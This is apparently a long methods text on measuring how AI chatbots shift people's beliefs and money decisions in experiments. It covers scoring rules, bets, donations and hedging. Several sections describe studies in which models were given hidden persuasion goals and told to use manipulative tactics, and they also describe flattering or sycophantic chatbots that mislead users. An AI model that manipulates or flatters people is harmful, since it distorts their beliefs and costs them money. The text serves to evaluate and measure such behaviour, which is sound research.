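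The constantly changing numbers on the screen plausibly caused the Pittsburgh result by drawing people's attention away from the question. Clumsy use of the slider can't explain it by itself, because the group that saw no winning chances used a slider too. The gap between even and uneven odds also remained when Danz and colleagues ignored errors of up to five points. If distraction was the cause, a researcher could avoid much of the problem by taking the numbers off the screen.

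### How the bias distorts the effect of advice

Like the shading that risk aversion causes under the quadratic rule, this pull is stronger for more extreme beliefs, so it doesn't cancel out when the researcher compares groups.

Danz and colleagues estimate that reports moved about 15% of the way to 50% when the true odds were 30% or 70%, and about 29% of the way when they were 20% or 80%. Suppose a chatbot raises people's belief that a venture will succeed from 70% to 80%. With shifts of that size, the average reports would be about 67% and 71%, so the researcher would measure a rise of about 4 percentage points instead of 10.

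The distortion can make harmful advice look helpful. Suppose the true chance is 0.80 and people without advice know it, but a flattering chatbot persuades others that it is 0.90. If both groups' reports move 29% of the way to 50%, the average report is about 0.71 without advice and 0.78 with it. The misled group then appears closer to the truth. Larger samples would make the researcher more confident in this wrong conclusion.

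Danz and colleagues saw a similar loss in a study of gender and competition. Participants added up numbers, chose whether to compete in a four-person tournament and estimated their chance of ranking first. When they weren't shown the lottery chances attached to their estimates, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women with the same performance. When they were shown the chances, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. With only 74 and 68 people in the two samples, the difference between these gaps has a margin of error of about 15 points. The direction fits the theory, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish how much the display shrank the gap.

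Biased reports can also mislead researchers who use beliefs to explain decisions. In the tournament study, differences in confidence explained part of the gender gap in competing, but only when participants had not seen their winning chances. Similarly, if a chatbot leads people to invest by making them overconfident, but the payment rule hides the overconfidence, a researcher may conclude that the chatbot changed their decisions without changing their beliefs.

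### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is to tell participants that accurate answers give them the best chance of winning, without giving the numbers. This worked well in Pittsburgh, and adding a short description of the random draws did little harm. Participants could ask for the full details at the end, and only one of the 60 in that group did. Danz and colleagues are still uneasy about this remedy, because participants are supposed to respond to the incentives themselves, not to the experimenter's assurance.

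Hiding the payment details may also make people try less on harder questions. When Healy and Kagel asked pairs to update a probability after one piece of evidence, 73% of the pairs that saw no payment details got it wrong, compared with 60% under the binarized rule and 54% with the price list. Only about 30 pairs saw no payment details, so the difference could be due to chance. But the questions people bring to a chatbot are more like this task than like reading a number off a screen.

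Telling participants that the truth pays best is easier to justify with a price list, because it is then true for more people. Healy and Kagel recommend using a price list, explaining it only in the instructions, and giving participants this assurance. *Belief Elicitation* (Healy and Leo, 2024) reviews the full range of methods for experimenters, and *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* (Healy) gives the practical details. Participants should type a number for a single switch point instead of ticking rows, and the list can sit in an optional pop-up window. To learn what people expect others to do, the researcher should ask for the chance that one randomly chosen person will take a given action, which is simpler than asking for a percentage of the group. The main drawback of the price list is that a false answer lowers the chance of winning by only half as much as under the binarized rule.

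The third approach is to measure the distortion and undo it. One version estimates each person's attitude to risk from separate gambles and works out which belief would have led to her report. Healy and Kagel cite a 2014 experiment in which quadratic reports corrected for risk attitude did about as well as binarized ones. But Danz and colleagues found that risk attitude didn't predict false reports even when the quadratic rule paid in money, so this correction may address the wrong cause. Healy also warns that how cautious someone is in one setting often hardly predicts how she behaves in another.

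The known-odds correction in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (Theo Offerman and others, 2009) has the advantage of working whether the distortion comes from caution or from a liking for even chances. It still assumes that people hold exact beliefs and distort them in a stable way. In a study of AI advice, the researcher should ask every group the known-odds questions after the chat, in case the conversation changes how people use the scale.

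Even without a correction, a few questions about urns or dice are worth including to check that the screen works. If participants report 70% when they know the odds are 80%, the researcher learns this before she interprets their answers about the venture. This check is especially useful online, where most experiments on chatbots take place. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the paper *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, reports that the binarized rule did poorly at every level of numerical skill. Random-price methods worked better for the more numerate, and unpaid answers were at least about as accurate as paid ones. But unpaid answers could pass this check and still mislead, because a participant with no motive to misstate the odds of an urn may want to agree with a chatbot she has just enjoyed talking to.

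Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less precision, because a researcher often needs to know only whether a belief is above some threshold. The participant with $10 should invest only if the venture's chance of success is above one-third, so the researcher can offer her a single choice between $8 if the venture succeeds and a one-in-three chance of $8. If she invests and also picks the bet on the venture, she probably overestimates its chance of success. If she invests but picks the one-in-three chance, she probably knows that the odds are poor and wants to gamble anyway.

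## Using bets, investments and donations

Researchers can also learn what people think from how they spend money. A participant who says a venture will probably succeed may hesitate to buy a bet on it. Bets, investments, donations and extra work are easy to explain, and they resemble everyday decisions more than a choice between lottery tickets does. But people have several reasons to spend money, and a chatbot could have changed any of them.

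| Design | What the researcher learns | What else affects the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A bet at stated odds | Whether a belief is above or below a threshold | Taste for risk, enjoyment of betting, trust in whoever offers the bet |
| A bonus to keep or invest | Whether the investment seems worth the risk, and how much to stake | Taste for risk, treating a bonus as free money |
| A donation | How much someone will give up for a cause | Generosity, wealth, the wish to look good |
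| Extra work | How much time someone will spend | The value of her time, boredom, skill |

### What a bet shows about belief

Suppose the researcher offers the participant a ticket that costs $3 and pays $10 if the venture succeeds. If the participant thinks the chance of success is p, the ticket is worth p × $10 to her on average, so she should buy it if p is above 30%. The researcher concludes that she puts the chance at 30% or more if she buys the ticket, and at 30% or less if she refuses. A second offer at a different price narrows the range. For example, if she would buy the ticket at $3 but not at $4, she puts the chance between 30% and 40%.

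Researchers can use the same ticket to measure harm because they know the true chance of winning is 25%. The ticket is worth $2.50 and costs $3, so each buyer loses 50 cents on average. If 20 of 100 people buy it without advice and 45 of 100 buy it after talking to a chatbot, the advice adds 25 buyers per 100 people, for an average harm of 12.5 cents per person.

A single bet is a poor measure of how far beliefs moved. If people buy a ticket only when their estimate is above 30%, a chatbot that raised everyone's estimate from 5% to 28% would lead to no extra purchases, while one that raised it from 29% to 31% would lead everyone to buy a ticket.

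These bounds assume that she cares only about her average payment. Suppose instead that she has the square-root utility used earlier and counts only the $10 she holds. She will then buy the $3 ticket only if she thinks the chance of success is at least 35%. Her purchase still shows that her belief is above 30%, but her refusal no longer shows that it is below 30%, because she might think the chance is 33% and dislike the risk. Someone who enjoys long shots may buy the ticket while believing that the chance is only 20%, so her purchase doesn't show that her belief is above 30%, though her refusal still shows that it is below 30%.

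The researcher can detect caution by also selling a ticket against the venture, which costs $7 and pays $10 if the venture fails. Anyone who cares only about the average payment should want one of the two tickets, unless she thinks the chance of success is exactly 30%. The cautious participant refuses both whenever she puts the chance of success between about 24% and 35%. If many people refuse both tickets, the researcher knows that refusals reflect caution as much as belief. Comparing the bet with a known chance of winning the same prize, as in the matching-probability method, removes most of this problem.

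A participant may also suspect that a researcher who is willing to sell the ticket for $3 knows it is worth less. Drawing the price at random in front of her gives her less reason to infer the ticket's value from it.

### Keeping or investing a bonus

An investment task lets people choose how much to risk, which gives the researcher more detail than a yes or no. But the amount depends heavily on attitudes to risk. Suppose a participant can invest any part of her $10 in the venture that turns $10 into $30 or nothing, and she thinks the chance of success is 40%. She should invest everything if she cares only about the average payment, but only about $2 if she has square-root utility, which makes her more cautious. If a chatbot then persuades her that the chance is 50%, she should raise her investment to $5 if she is cautious, but she can't raise it if she was already investing everything.

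If a participant risks $5 instead of $2 after talking to a chatbot, it could have changed her forecast or made her less cautious, so the researcher should measure her belief separately. People may also be more willing to risk or give away a bonus they have just received than their own savings, so the amounts are a poor guide to what they would do with a pension.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

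Akbulut and colleagues used investments, donations and purchases in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy (3,603 people), finance (3,309) and health (3,189). In each experiment, participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as their support for a policy or the share of an imaginary sum they would put in one of two funds. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

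Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both groups. They told it to use manipulative tactics in one, and not to invent facts or deceive anyone in the other. A third group read flip cards that also argued for one side. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and faced two requests. One asked for a commitment without money, such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser, and the other involved a bonus. In the policy experiments, participants could give some of the bonus to a campaign group that shared their final view. In finance they could stake an extra bonus on their investment plan, and in health they could trade some of their bonus for a few days' supply of a food supplement.

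The table gives each result as an odds ratio with its 95% confidence interval. In finance, 713 people in the group whose AI used manipulative tactics staked some of their bonus and 431 did not, so the odds were 713/431, or 1.65. Among those who read flip cards, the odds were 531/489, or 1.09. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.52. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds were the same in both groups. The share who invested was 62% with the AI and 52% with the cards, so the ratio of 1.52 doesn't mean that 52% more people invested.

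| Outcome and instructions to the AI | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened, manipulative tactics | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Belief strengthened, hidden goal only | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Belief reversed, manipulative tactics | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Belief reversed, hidden goal only | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
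| Petition or adviser, manipulative tactics | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Petition or adviser, hidden goal only | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Money, manipulative tactics | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Money, hidden goal only | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

A belief counted as strengthened if someone who already leaned toward the AI's position moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. It counted as reversed if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

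In finance, both versions of the AI led more people to commit money than the cards did. In policy and health, the tests on money found no significant difference. In policy, about 14.6% of people in each AI group gave to a campaign, compared with 12.1% of those who read cards. Combining the two AI groups gives a difference of 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 4.9. This comparison was unplanned, so it is weak evidence of an effect, but the results don't show that the AI left donations unchanged. In health, the differences were about one percentage point or less.

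In finance, 49% of those who already leaned towards the promoted fund strengthened their view after talking to the manipulative AI, compared with 17% of those who read cards, a gap of 32 points. The gap in staking money was 10 points. Belief scores alone would have suggested a much larger effect on what people did with their bonus.

Telling the model to manipulate made no significant difference to what people did with their money in any of the three subjects, although it made manipulative language far more common in the policy conversations. Some tactics may have backfired. In an exploratory analysis of those conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while casting doubt on other sources of information was associated with more change in belief. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because the model may appeal to guilt more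 often when people resist.

The odds ratios compare the AI with flip cards, so they also depend on how persuasive the cards were. The cards in the health experiments took the form of reviews by other users and were more persuasive than the cards in the other experiments. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this as one reason the AI looked weak on health. Another possible reason is that participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its safety training. All participants read or heard one-sided arguments, so the study cannot show whether the AI left people worse off than no advice would have.

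How often participants committed money differed between every pair of the three countries, on every subject. These comparisons combine the AI groups with the card readers, so the differences may reflect how willing people were to spend a bonus rather than how strongly the AI influenced them.

### Would investing have cost participants money?

Akbulut and colleagues use changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for harmful outcomes, but they define a change as harmful only if it goes against the person's interests. It is possible to judge this roughly for the investment, because participants saw a payment table, but not for the donations.

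The extra bonus was £1 in the UK. A participant who invested it would get £2 if the plan gained more than 5% in what the researchers called a replay of past market data, £1 if it gained or lost no more than 5%, and 50p if it lost more than that. The researchers gave no probabilities. If the three results were equally likely, investing would return an average of (£2 + £1 + £0.50)/3, or about £1.17, a sixth more than keeping the £1. Even a cautious person should accept that, since someone with square-root utility, counting only this £1 and the guaranteed £1 bonus, would still be better off investing.

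Participants did get some information about the odds from the descriptions of the two funds. British and American participants read that the steady fund might gain about 8% in a good year and lose about 2% in a bad one. Under the payment rule, a good year would double the bonus and a bad year would return it in full. So if the replay covered a year like those described, participants could not lose money by investing if they had put no more than about an eighth of their plan in the risky fund and the rest in the steady one.

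The risky fund might gain or lose 25% or more, so a bad year would halve the bonus. Investing gains £1 in a good year and loses 50p in a bad one, so it makes money on average if more than a third of years are good. Indian participants read about slightly larger losses, but the steady fund's bad year, a loss of about 5%, was still at the cutoff for getting the full bonus back.

On this evidence, keeping the bonus was usually the worse choice. The manipulative AI raised the share of participants who invested by about 10 percentage points. If the three results were equally likely and everyone who invested staked the full £1, this increase would have made participants about 1.7p better off on average. The study shows that the AI influenced a decision about money, but the decision it encouraged was probably a good one.

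A second weakness of the measure is that participants could stake the bonus only on their own final plan, whichever fund it favoured. The published odds ratio also combines people the AI steered towards the steady fund with people it steered towards the risky one. A rise in staking could mean that the conversation made people more confident in any plan, or just more interested in the exercise, so it doesn't show that they took the risk the AI steered them towards.

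The researchers could turn the task into a test of harm by stating the probabilities and setting the payments so that investing loses money on average. For example, the bonus could double with a 20% chance, stay the same with a 20% chance and halve with a 60% chance. Staking £1 would then return 90p on average. Someone who enjoys risk might still reasonably accept, but an AI that raised the share of people investing by 10 points would cost the group an average of 1p per person, which the researchers could report as a loss.

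### Deception and belief in the payments

Nobody invested the bonuses, and the researchers made up the campaign groups in the policy experiments and the supplements in the health experiments. Participants had to stay in their browser window so that they couldn't look the groups up. At the end, they learned about these deceptions from a video and a written explanation, and had to pass a quiz on them.

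Economists would object to this even though nobody lost money, because a convincing story helps the laboratory that tells it but can leave other laboratories with suspicious participants. Akbulut and colleagues recruited from online platforms whose members often take part in many studies. Thousands of people have now passed a quiz confirming that a researcher's investment offer was fictional, and some of them will see a genuine offer in another researcher's experiment.

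Most economists accept that researchers may withhold the purpose of a study, since participants who know that an AI is trying to persuade them will behave differently. They object to false statements, especially about money. Researchers can therefore hide the AI's goal while paying participants exactly as promised.

The ethical argument for apparent stakes is that researchers should not let people suffer the consequences of advice from an AI that is trying to manipulate them. This argument is strong for the health experiments, because real stakes would have meant sending people pills that an AI had talked them into taking. It also has some force for the policy experiments, because real donations would have meant that an AI told to manipulate people was raising money for campaigns on one side of a political dispute.

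It is much weaker for the investment. Participants were guaranteed £1 and could have lost at most 50p of a bonus. Making the offer real would also have cost less than £2,000 in extra payments, even if the investments of all 1,930 people who chose to invest across the three groups had doubled. Where paying everyone is too expensive, the researcher can announce that a computer will pick one participant in ten and carry out her choice. The promise is then true, although each decision matters less to the person making it.

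If participants stop believing the payments are real, their choices become hypothetical and have the same problems as self-reports. Doubt can also push choices in either direction. Someone who thinks the charity is fake may keep her bonus, while someone who thinks the bonus is fake can donate all of it at no cost.

Doubts about whether the payment is real distort results most when they differ between groups. Participants in the finance experiments believed they were testing an AI investment platform, and a fluent conversation with a model may have made that story more convincing than a set of flip cards did. Suppose 60% of people who believe in the payment invest, compared with 30% of those who don't, and 90% of AI users believe in it but only 70% of card readers do. Then 57% of AI users and 51% of card readers invest, a six-point gap unrelated to persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues tested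 whether participants understood the payment rule, but none of their published survey questions covers whether participants believed it. Researchers can ask about this just before they debrief participants, and compare the groups' answers.

The paper calls its design incentive compatible. That is accurate only for participants who believed the offer, because the payment rule never operated.

### Donations of real money

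Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of AI with professional canvassers, because the donations were real. To give the canvassers a fair chance, they chose Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They paid the 18 canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to those who raised the most. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

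In the experiment, 2,888 participants each had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away. Some talked to the AI, some talked to a canvasser, and the control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. People who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more than the control group (95% confidence interval 16.6p to 26.0p). Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more (1.5p to 11.6p).

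Most of the AI's advantage over the canvassers seems to have come from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and donors gave 12.9p more on average. The difference in gift size is harder to interpret because it compares only donors, and the AI and the canvassers may have persuaded different sorts of people. The canvassers also had to type their messages live, without pasting in prepared text, which is not how they usually raise money. The result is therefore little evidence of how the AI would compare with a canvasser on a doorstep.

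This is good evidence that the AI influenced donations, because participants gave the charity money they could have kept, and the control group shows how much they would have given anyway. It is not evidence of harm, because donors may be glad they gave, and an AI that only told them true and relevant facts could have had the same effect. To test for harm, the researchers could correct any false claims about the charity and let donors change their gifts. They could also offer every donor a refund a day later, when the conversation is no longer fresh, and see whether donors who had talked to the AI were more likely to accept.

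Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again about four and a half months later and gave them a new £1 to keep or donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. This suggests that one conversation had no large lasting effect on generosity, so a measure taken minutes after a chat may be a poor guide to a user's spending over a year. The result doesn't show regret, since people who felt misled might be expected to give less than the control group.

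### Paid and unpaid effort

Effort tasks are useful when a researcher doesn't want to give participants money to spend, or suspects that they treat a bonus as free money. She might let people transcribe lines of text for ten minutes and ask them, before each line, whether the 5p payment should go to them or to a charity. Someone who transcribes ten lines for the charity gives up 50p they earned. Clicking a screen to raise money, as in the petition experiments, is similar, though participants give up only a little time and put up with a little boredom.

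The burden of such tasks varies from person to person. Ten minutes of transcription is a heavy burden for someone who has to collect their children, but almost none for someone who finds typing restful. Random assignment balances these differences between groups, so a researcher can still conclude that a chatbot increased effort. But she can't express the increase in money without knowing how much each person valued the time.

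Paid work can reveal a costly mistake if the participant has to choose between tasks. Suppose she can transcribe easy lines for 5p each or difficult ones for 12p each, and she chooses the difficult ones after a chatbot assures her that she has the skill for them. In ten minutes she finishes four and earns 48p, when she could have finished 12 easy lines and earned 60p, so her overconfidence costs her 12p. To calculate this loss, the researcher has to measure how well the participant does at both tasks, for instance in a paid practice round before the chat. The researcher also has to consider that the participant may have found the difficult lines more interesting and thought this worth 12p.

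### How AI developers measure manipulation

Some AI companies now test how well new models can manipulate people, and they publish the results. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities xAI assessed. Google has described its method in more detail, and Google DeepMind (2026) calls evaluations like those of Akbulut and colleagues the foundation for how it tests its models.

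Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, and 189 read flash cards. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition, and reported odds ratios. Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the flash cards on most measures, but did not differ significantly from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro.

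An experiment of that size can detect only fairly large effects on what people do with their money. If about one person in eight donates after reading the cards, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is nearly six percentage points. The later policy experiments found a difference of 2.6 points, which this experiment would probably have missed. Opinion scores change more, so they are likely to have the most influence on any overall judgement.

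Google uses the results to decide whether a model is close to a "critical capability level", at which it could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches this level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets lower alert thresholds, based on test results and expert opinion, that prompt a closer review. The 2025 report places Gemini 3 Pro well below the alert threshold for manipulation but doesn't give the odds ratio that would trigger the alert, so outsiders can't tell how much more persuasive a model would have to become to reach it.

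The method was still in use in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model had some ability to influence people in behavioural studies, but fell below the alert threshold. It adds that tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and that people could misuse a model on a large scale.

The odds ratios have a more basic limitation as a warning of severe harm. They compare a model with a set of cards, so the model looks safer when the cards are more persuasive. They also count a donation or a signature the same way whether it was wise or foolish. A developer could add a decision with a known cost, such as a real bet at stated odds that loses money on average, and report how many pence the model's persuasion cost each participant. If some participants made the same decision without advice, that figure would not depend on the quality of the cards, though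 it would still come from small stakes.

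## Preventing hedging between paid questions

A participant who is paid for both her forecast and her investment can use one to insure the other, which economists call hedging. For example, if she has money in the venture, she can report a lower chance of success than she believes, so that her forecast pays well if the venture fails.

### How hedging distorts answers

Suppose a participant thinks an event has a 0.70 chance of happening. Her decision earns her £4 if it happens and nothing if it doesn't, and her forecast earns up to £4 under the quadratic rule. She has square-root utility and no other income. Her best report is the q that maximizes

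0.7√(4 + 4[1 − (1 − q)²]) + 0.3√(4[1 − q²]),

which is about 0.58. If the researcher paid only for the forecast, risk aversion alone would lead her to report about 0.65. By saying 0.58 instead of 0.70, she gives up 35p if the event happens and gains 61p if it doesn't. This insurance costs her about 6p on average.

In some designs, hedging makes a person's report uninformative about what she believes. Armantier and Treich analyse a risk-averse person who can also bet on the event she is forecasting. Each dollar invested in the venture gains $2 if it succeeds and is lost if it fails. Their result implies that such a person, if she invests some but not all of her $10, should report a chance of exactly one-third, whatever she believes.

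To see why, suppose she reports one-half. By lowering her report slightly, she might give up 10 cents if the venture succeeds and gain 10 cents if it fails. Investing another 10 cents would gain her 20 cents if the venture succeeds and lose her 10 cents if it fails. Together, the two changes leave her 10 cents better off after a success and no worse off after a failure. She can keep gaining this way until her report reaches one-third. If she is more optimistic, she should invest more, but her report stays at one-third until she has invested everything.

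Hedging can distort the decision too. Armantier and Treich show that when a bet's possible gain exceeds its possible loss, the forecast payment can make the bet worth taking even if it loses money on average. The researcher might then blame the chatbot for a loss that the payment scheme encouraged.

### Mistaking hedging for an effect of advice

Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because advice can change how much money people have at risk and therefore how much they hedge. Suppose everyone has £4, can stake any part of it on an event at even odds, and can earn up to £4 more for a forecast. Everyone believes the chance of the event is 0.70. People without advice stake £1, but a chatbot's advice leads its users to stake £3. With square-root utility, people do best to report about 0.65 without advice and 0.58 with it. The researcher would conclude that the chatbot made people less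 confident, although everyone still believes the chance is 0.70.

If the chatbot had also raised its users' belief to 0.77, both groups would report about 0.65. The researcher would then miss the overconfidence and might conclude that the chatbot had made people more willing to gamble.

A sycophantic chatbot can make errors from hedging harder to detect. If it encourages each participant to bet on the result they already expect, those who bet on the event will understate its chance and those who bet against it will overstate it, so the errors can cancel out in the average. The researcher can detect them by converting each report into the chance that the participant's own bet will win, which both errors understate.

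A participant could also describe the payment rules to the chatbot and ask how to earn the most. A capable chatbot might explain the hedge, which people in the no-advice group would have to work out for themselves. Researchers can check the transcripts for such exchanges.

### Evidence that people hedge

*Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) compared students paid for both a decision and a belief with students paid for one of the two at random. In the first experiment, 60 students in London decided whether to trust a partner, who could repay or exploit that trust. They also guessed how many of the nine other people in the session would repay it. A hedger would trust the partner but make a pessimistic guess.

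There was no sign of hedging. Of the 30 students paid for both, 16 chose to trust, compared with 17 of the 30 paid for one. Among those who trusted, the average guess was 6.13 for students paid for both and 6.18 for those paid for one. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards. However, hedging made sense only for people with a narrow range of beliefs. Another version with the same incentives, presented as a financial investment, also produced no evidence of hedging.

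The second experiment, with 114 students in Copenhagen, made the hedge obvious. Students chose X or Y and won money if their partner chose the other letter. They also guessed the partner's letter. Anyone who chose X and guessed X was certain to win one of the two tasks. When both tasks paid, 13 of 40 students (33%) confidently guessed the same letter they had chosen, compared with 12 of 74 (16%) when only one task paid.

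That difference is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 33 percentage points. The students' explanations are stronger evidence, since 15 of the 40 described the hedge in their own words, compared with two of the 74. Some of those 15 did not hedge themselves, but expected their partners to and chose accordingly. So when participants' earnings depend on each other, hedging can change the decisions of people who don't hedge.

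In Armantier and Treich's experiment in Ouagadougou, four groups had other money at stake on the events they were forecasting. Two groups received a bonus if the event happened. The other two received 2,000 CFA francs for each event, which they could keep or bet on that event. Forecasts earned up to 4,000 francs (about $9). The table shows the probability at which reports were accurate on average, below which they were too high and above which they were too low. It also shows the report that the fitted curves imply for an 80% chance.

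| Other money at stake | Accurate at, in theory | Accurate at, in practice | Report for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% | 74% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs | 25% | 43% | 69% |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs | Reports always too low | 39% | 64% |
| Bet that doubles | 50% | 49% | 69% |
| Bet that quadruples | 25% | 40% | 64% |

Armantier and Treich also found that people who bet more on an event distorted their reports more, a pattern that would make an advised group's reports differ from an unadvised group's. But participants hedged much less than the theory predicts. The sums were also large for them (8,000 francs was about a fifth of a new graduate's monthly salary), so a study with £1 bonuses might see less hedging.

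The two sets of experiments suggest that hedging is a serious risk when a bet and a forecast about the same event appear side by side, as they do in many investment tasks, and a smaller risk when the link between them is hard to see.

### Paying one question at random

The standard remedy is to tell participants that they will be paid for only one question, which a computer will pick after they have answered them all. In the £4 example, the participant is then never paid for both the decision and the forecast, so she cannot use one to offset a bad result on the other. Her best report returns to 0.65, and rises to 0.70 if she is paid for the forecast in chances of winning a prize. Blanco and colleagues doubled the payments to keep the average payment for each task the same.

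Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) analysed how to pay people for a series of tasks. Paying for one randomly chosen task is the only incentive-compatible method if researchers want to allow for a wide range of preferences, according to the summary of their result in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026). The method relies on the condition that if a participant replaces one answer with an option she likes better and leaves the rest alone, she never likes the whole set of answers less.

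Some people violate this condition. In the groups paid for one task, four of the Copenhagen students deliberately chose and guessed the same letter, as did six more in other versions of the experiment. They wanted one of their two answers to be right, which guaranteed them a 50% chance of winning. This choice makes sense for a person who dislikes unknown odds, though someone who trusts her own forecast can do better than 50%. Blanco and colleagues told 48 students that one task could not compensate for the other. Of these students, 17% made hedge-like choices, about the same as the 15% among those who didn't get the explanation. The explanation may still help participants who are simply confused.

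Other remedies are weaker. Paying very little for the forecast reduces the reason to hedge, but it also gives participants less reason to think about their answer. The researcher can settle the investment and the forecast with separate draws, but a participant who is unsure of the odds can still hedge, because poor odds would hurt her on both. Paying for everything in chances of winning a prize prevents hedging in theory, but it also removes the effect of risk aversion on the investment, which the researcher may want to observe.

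### When random payment is not enough

Azrieli and colleagues assume that the questions are fixed in advance, but a question about the participant's own choice changes when she changes that choice. Pęski and Stewart show that she may then earn more by making a choice she considers worse, even if only one task pays.

Suppose a participant thinks the venture has a 35% chance of success. Investing her $10 would return $10.50 on average, so she should invest. The researcher also asks how likely her choice is to turn out better than the alternative. He pays for her answer using the matching-probability method, with an $8 prize, and a coin toss decides whether she is paid for the investment or the answer.

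Under this method, a participant who truthfully reports a chance of q wins the prize with probability (1 + q²)/2. If she invests, her honest answer is 35% and she has a 56% chance of the prize. If she keeps her money, her honest answer is 65% and her chance is 71%. Over both tasks, she earns about 35 cents more on average by keeping her money. If the true chance is 25% and a chatbot has persuaded her that it is 35%, the payment for the second question would hide the harm.

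The researcher can avoid this by asking how likely the venture is to succeed. The answer gives him the same information, and the question doesn't depend on what the participant chose.

The payment rule can also create the problem by rewarding a participant for choosing an answer she believes is wrong. Suppose a multiple-choice question pays £2 for a right answer, and the researcher then asks how likely the chosen answer is to be right, using the binarized scoring rule with a £5 prize. The participant thinks A has a 40% chance of being right, B and C have 30% each, and D is certainly wrong. If she chooses A and reports 40%, she has a 76% chance of winning the £5 prize. If she chooses D and reports zero, she is certain to win it. If a coin toss decides which of the two tasks is paid, choosing A earns her £2.30 on average and choosing D earns her £2.50.

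If a chatbot correctly ruled out D, its users could use this trick, and their deliberate mistakes would look like harm from the advice. The matching-probability method removes the incentive, because it gives them a 58% chance of winning the £5 with A and a 50% chance with D.

Pęski and Stewart give a general test. Let u(a; θ) be what choice a earns when the outcome is θ, and let X(a; θ) be the quantity whose average the researcher asks for. A question is safe in any decision if

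X(a; θ) = u(a; θ) + d(θ),

where d(θ) is something the choice can't affect. Rescaled versions are safe too, as are questions that don't depend on the choice at all. Safe means that some payment rule, usually a version of the matching-probability method, rewards the honest answer without changing which choice is best.

| Question | Safe? |
|---|---|
| How likely is the venture to succeed? | Yes |
| How much do you expect your choice to earn? | Yes |
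| How much less will it earn, on average, than whichever option turns out best? | Yes |
| How likely is your multiple-choice answer to be right? | Yes, if wrong answers earn nothing |
| How many answers do you expect to get right? | Yes, if each right answer earns the same |
| How much better did you do in the second half of the test? | Yes, if the payment for this answer isn't too large |
| How likely is your estimate to be within five points of the truth? | No, if closer estimates earn more |
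| How likely is your score to be above a certain level? | No |

By hedging between questions, a participant can raise her chance of reaching a target score while lowering her average score. Pęski and Stewart imagine a test that asks the same question four times, with four possible answers. Someone who gives a different answer each time is certain to get exactly one right. If she thinks the most likely answer has a 40% chance of being correct, repeating it would get her 1.6 right on average, but she would have a 60% chance of getting none.

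Pęski and Stewart recommend measuring confidence with the third question in the table, which measures expected regret. A participant who invests her $10 and thinks the chance of success is 40% should answer $6, because she has a 60% chance of losing the $10 she could have kept. Many people would find this harder to answer than a question about how sure they are, so a researcher should pilot it.

These results describe what a calculating participant would do. Few people in the London experiment seem to have looked for a simpler hedge, so most would probably miss these opportunities too. But with safe questions, the researcher can truthfully tell participants that they will earn the most by treating each task separately and reporting what they believe. A similar assurance worked well in Pittsburgh.

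### Stakes outside the study

A participant may already have a stake in the event they are forecasting. Someone who owns a company's shares and forecasts their price is in the same position as someone who has bet on them. Paying for one randomly chosen question doesn't help, because the shares gain or lose value whichever question the computer picks.

The size of the distortion depends on how much of a participant's wealth is at stake. Suppose she has square-root utility and will have £10,000 if the event happens and £5,000 if it doesn't. A small prize is worth more to her when she is poorer, so if she believes the probability is 0.70, she maximizes her expected utility by reporting about 0.62. If the event would change her wealth from £20,000 to only £20,500, her best report is almost exactly 0.70. Paying in chances of winning a prize doesn't correct the distortion, because the prize is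 still worth more to her if the event doesn't happen. A researcher who doesn't know how her wealth depends on the event can't calculate a correction.

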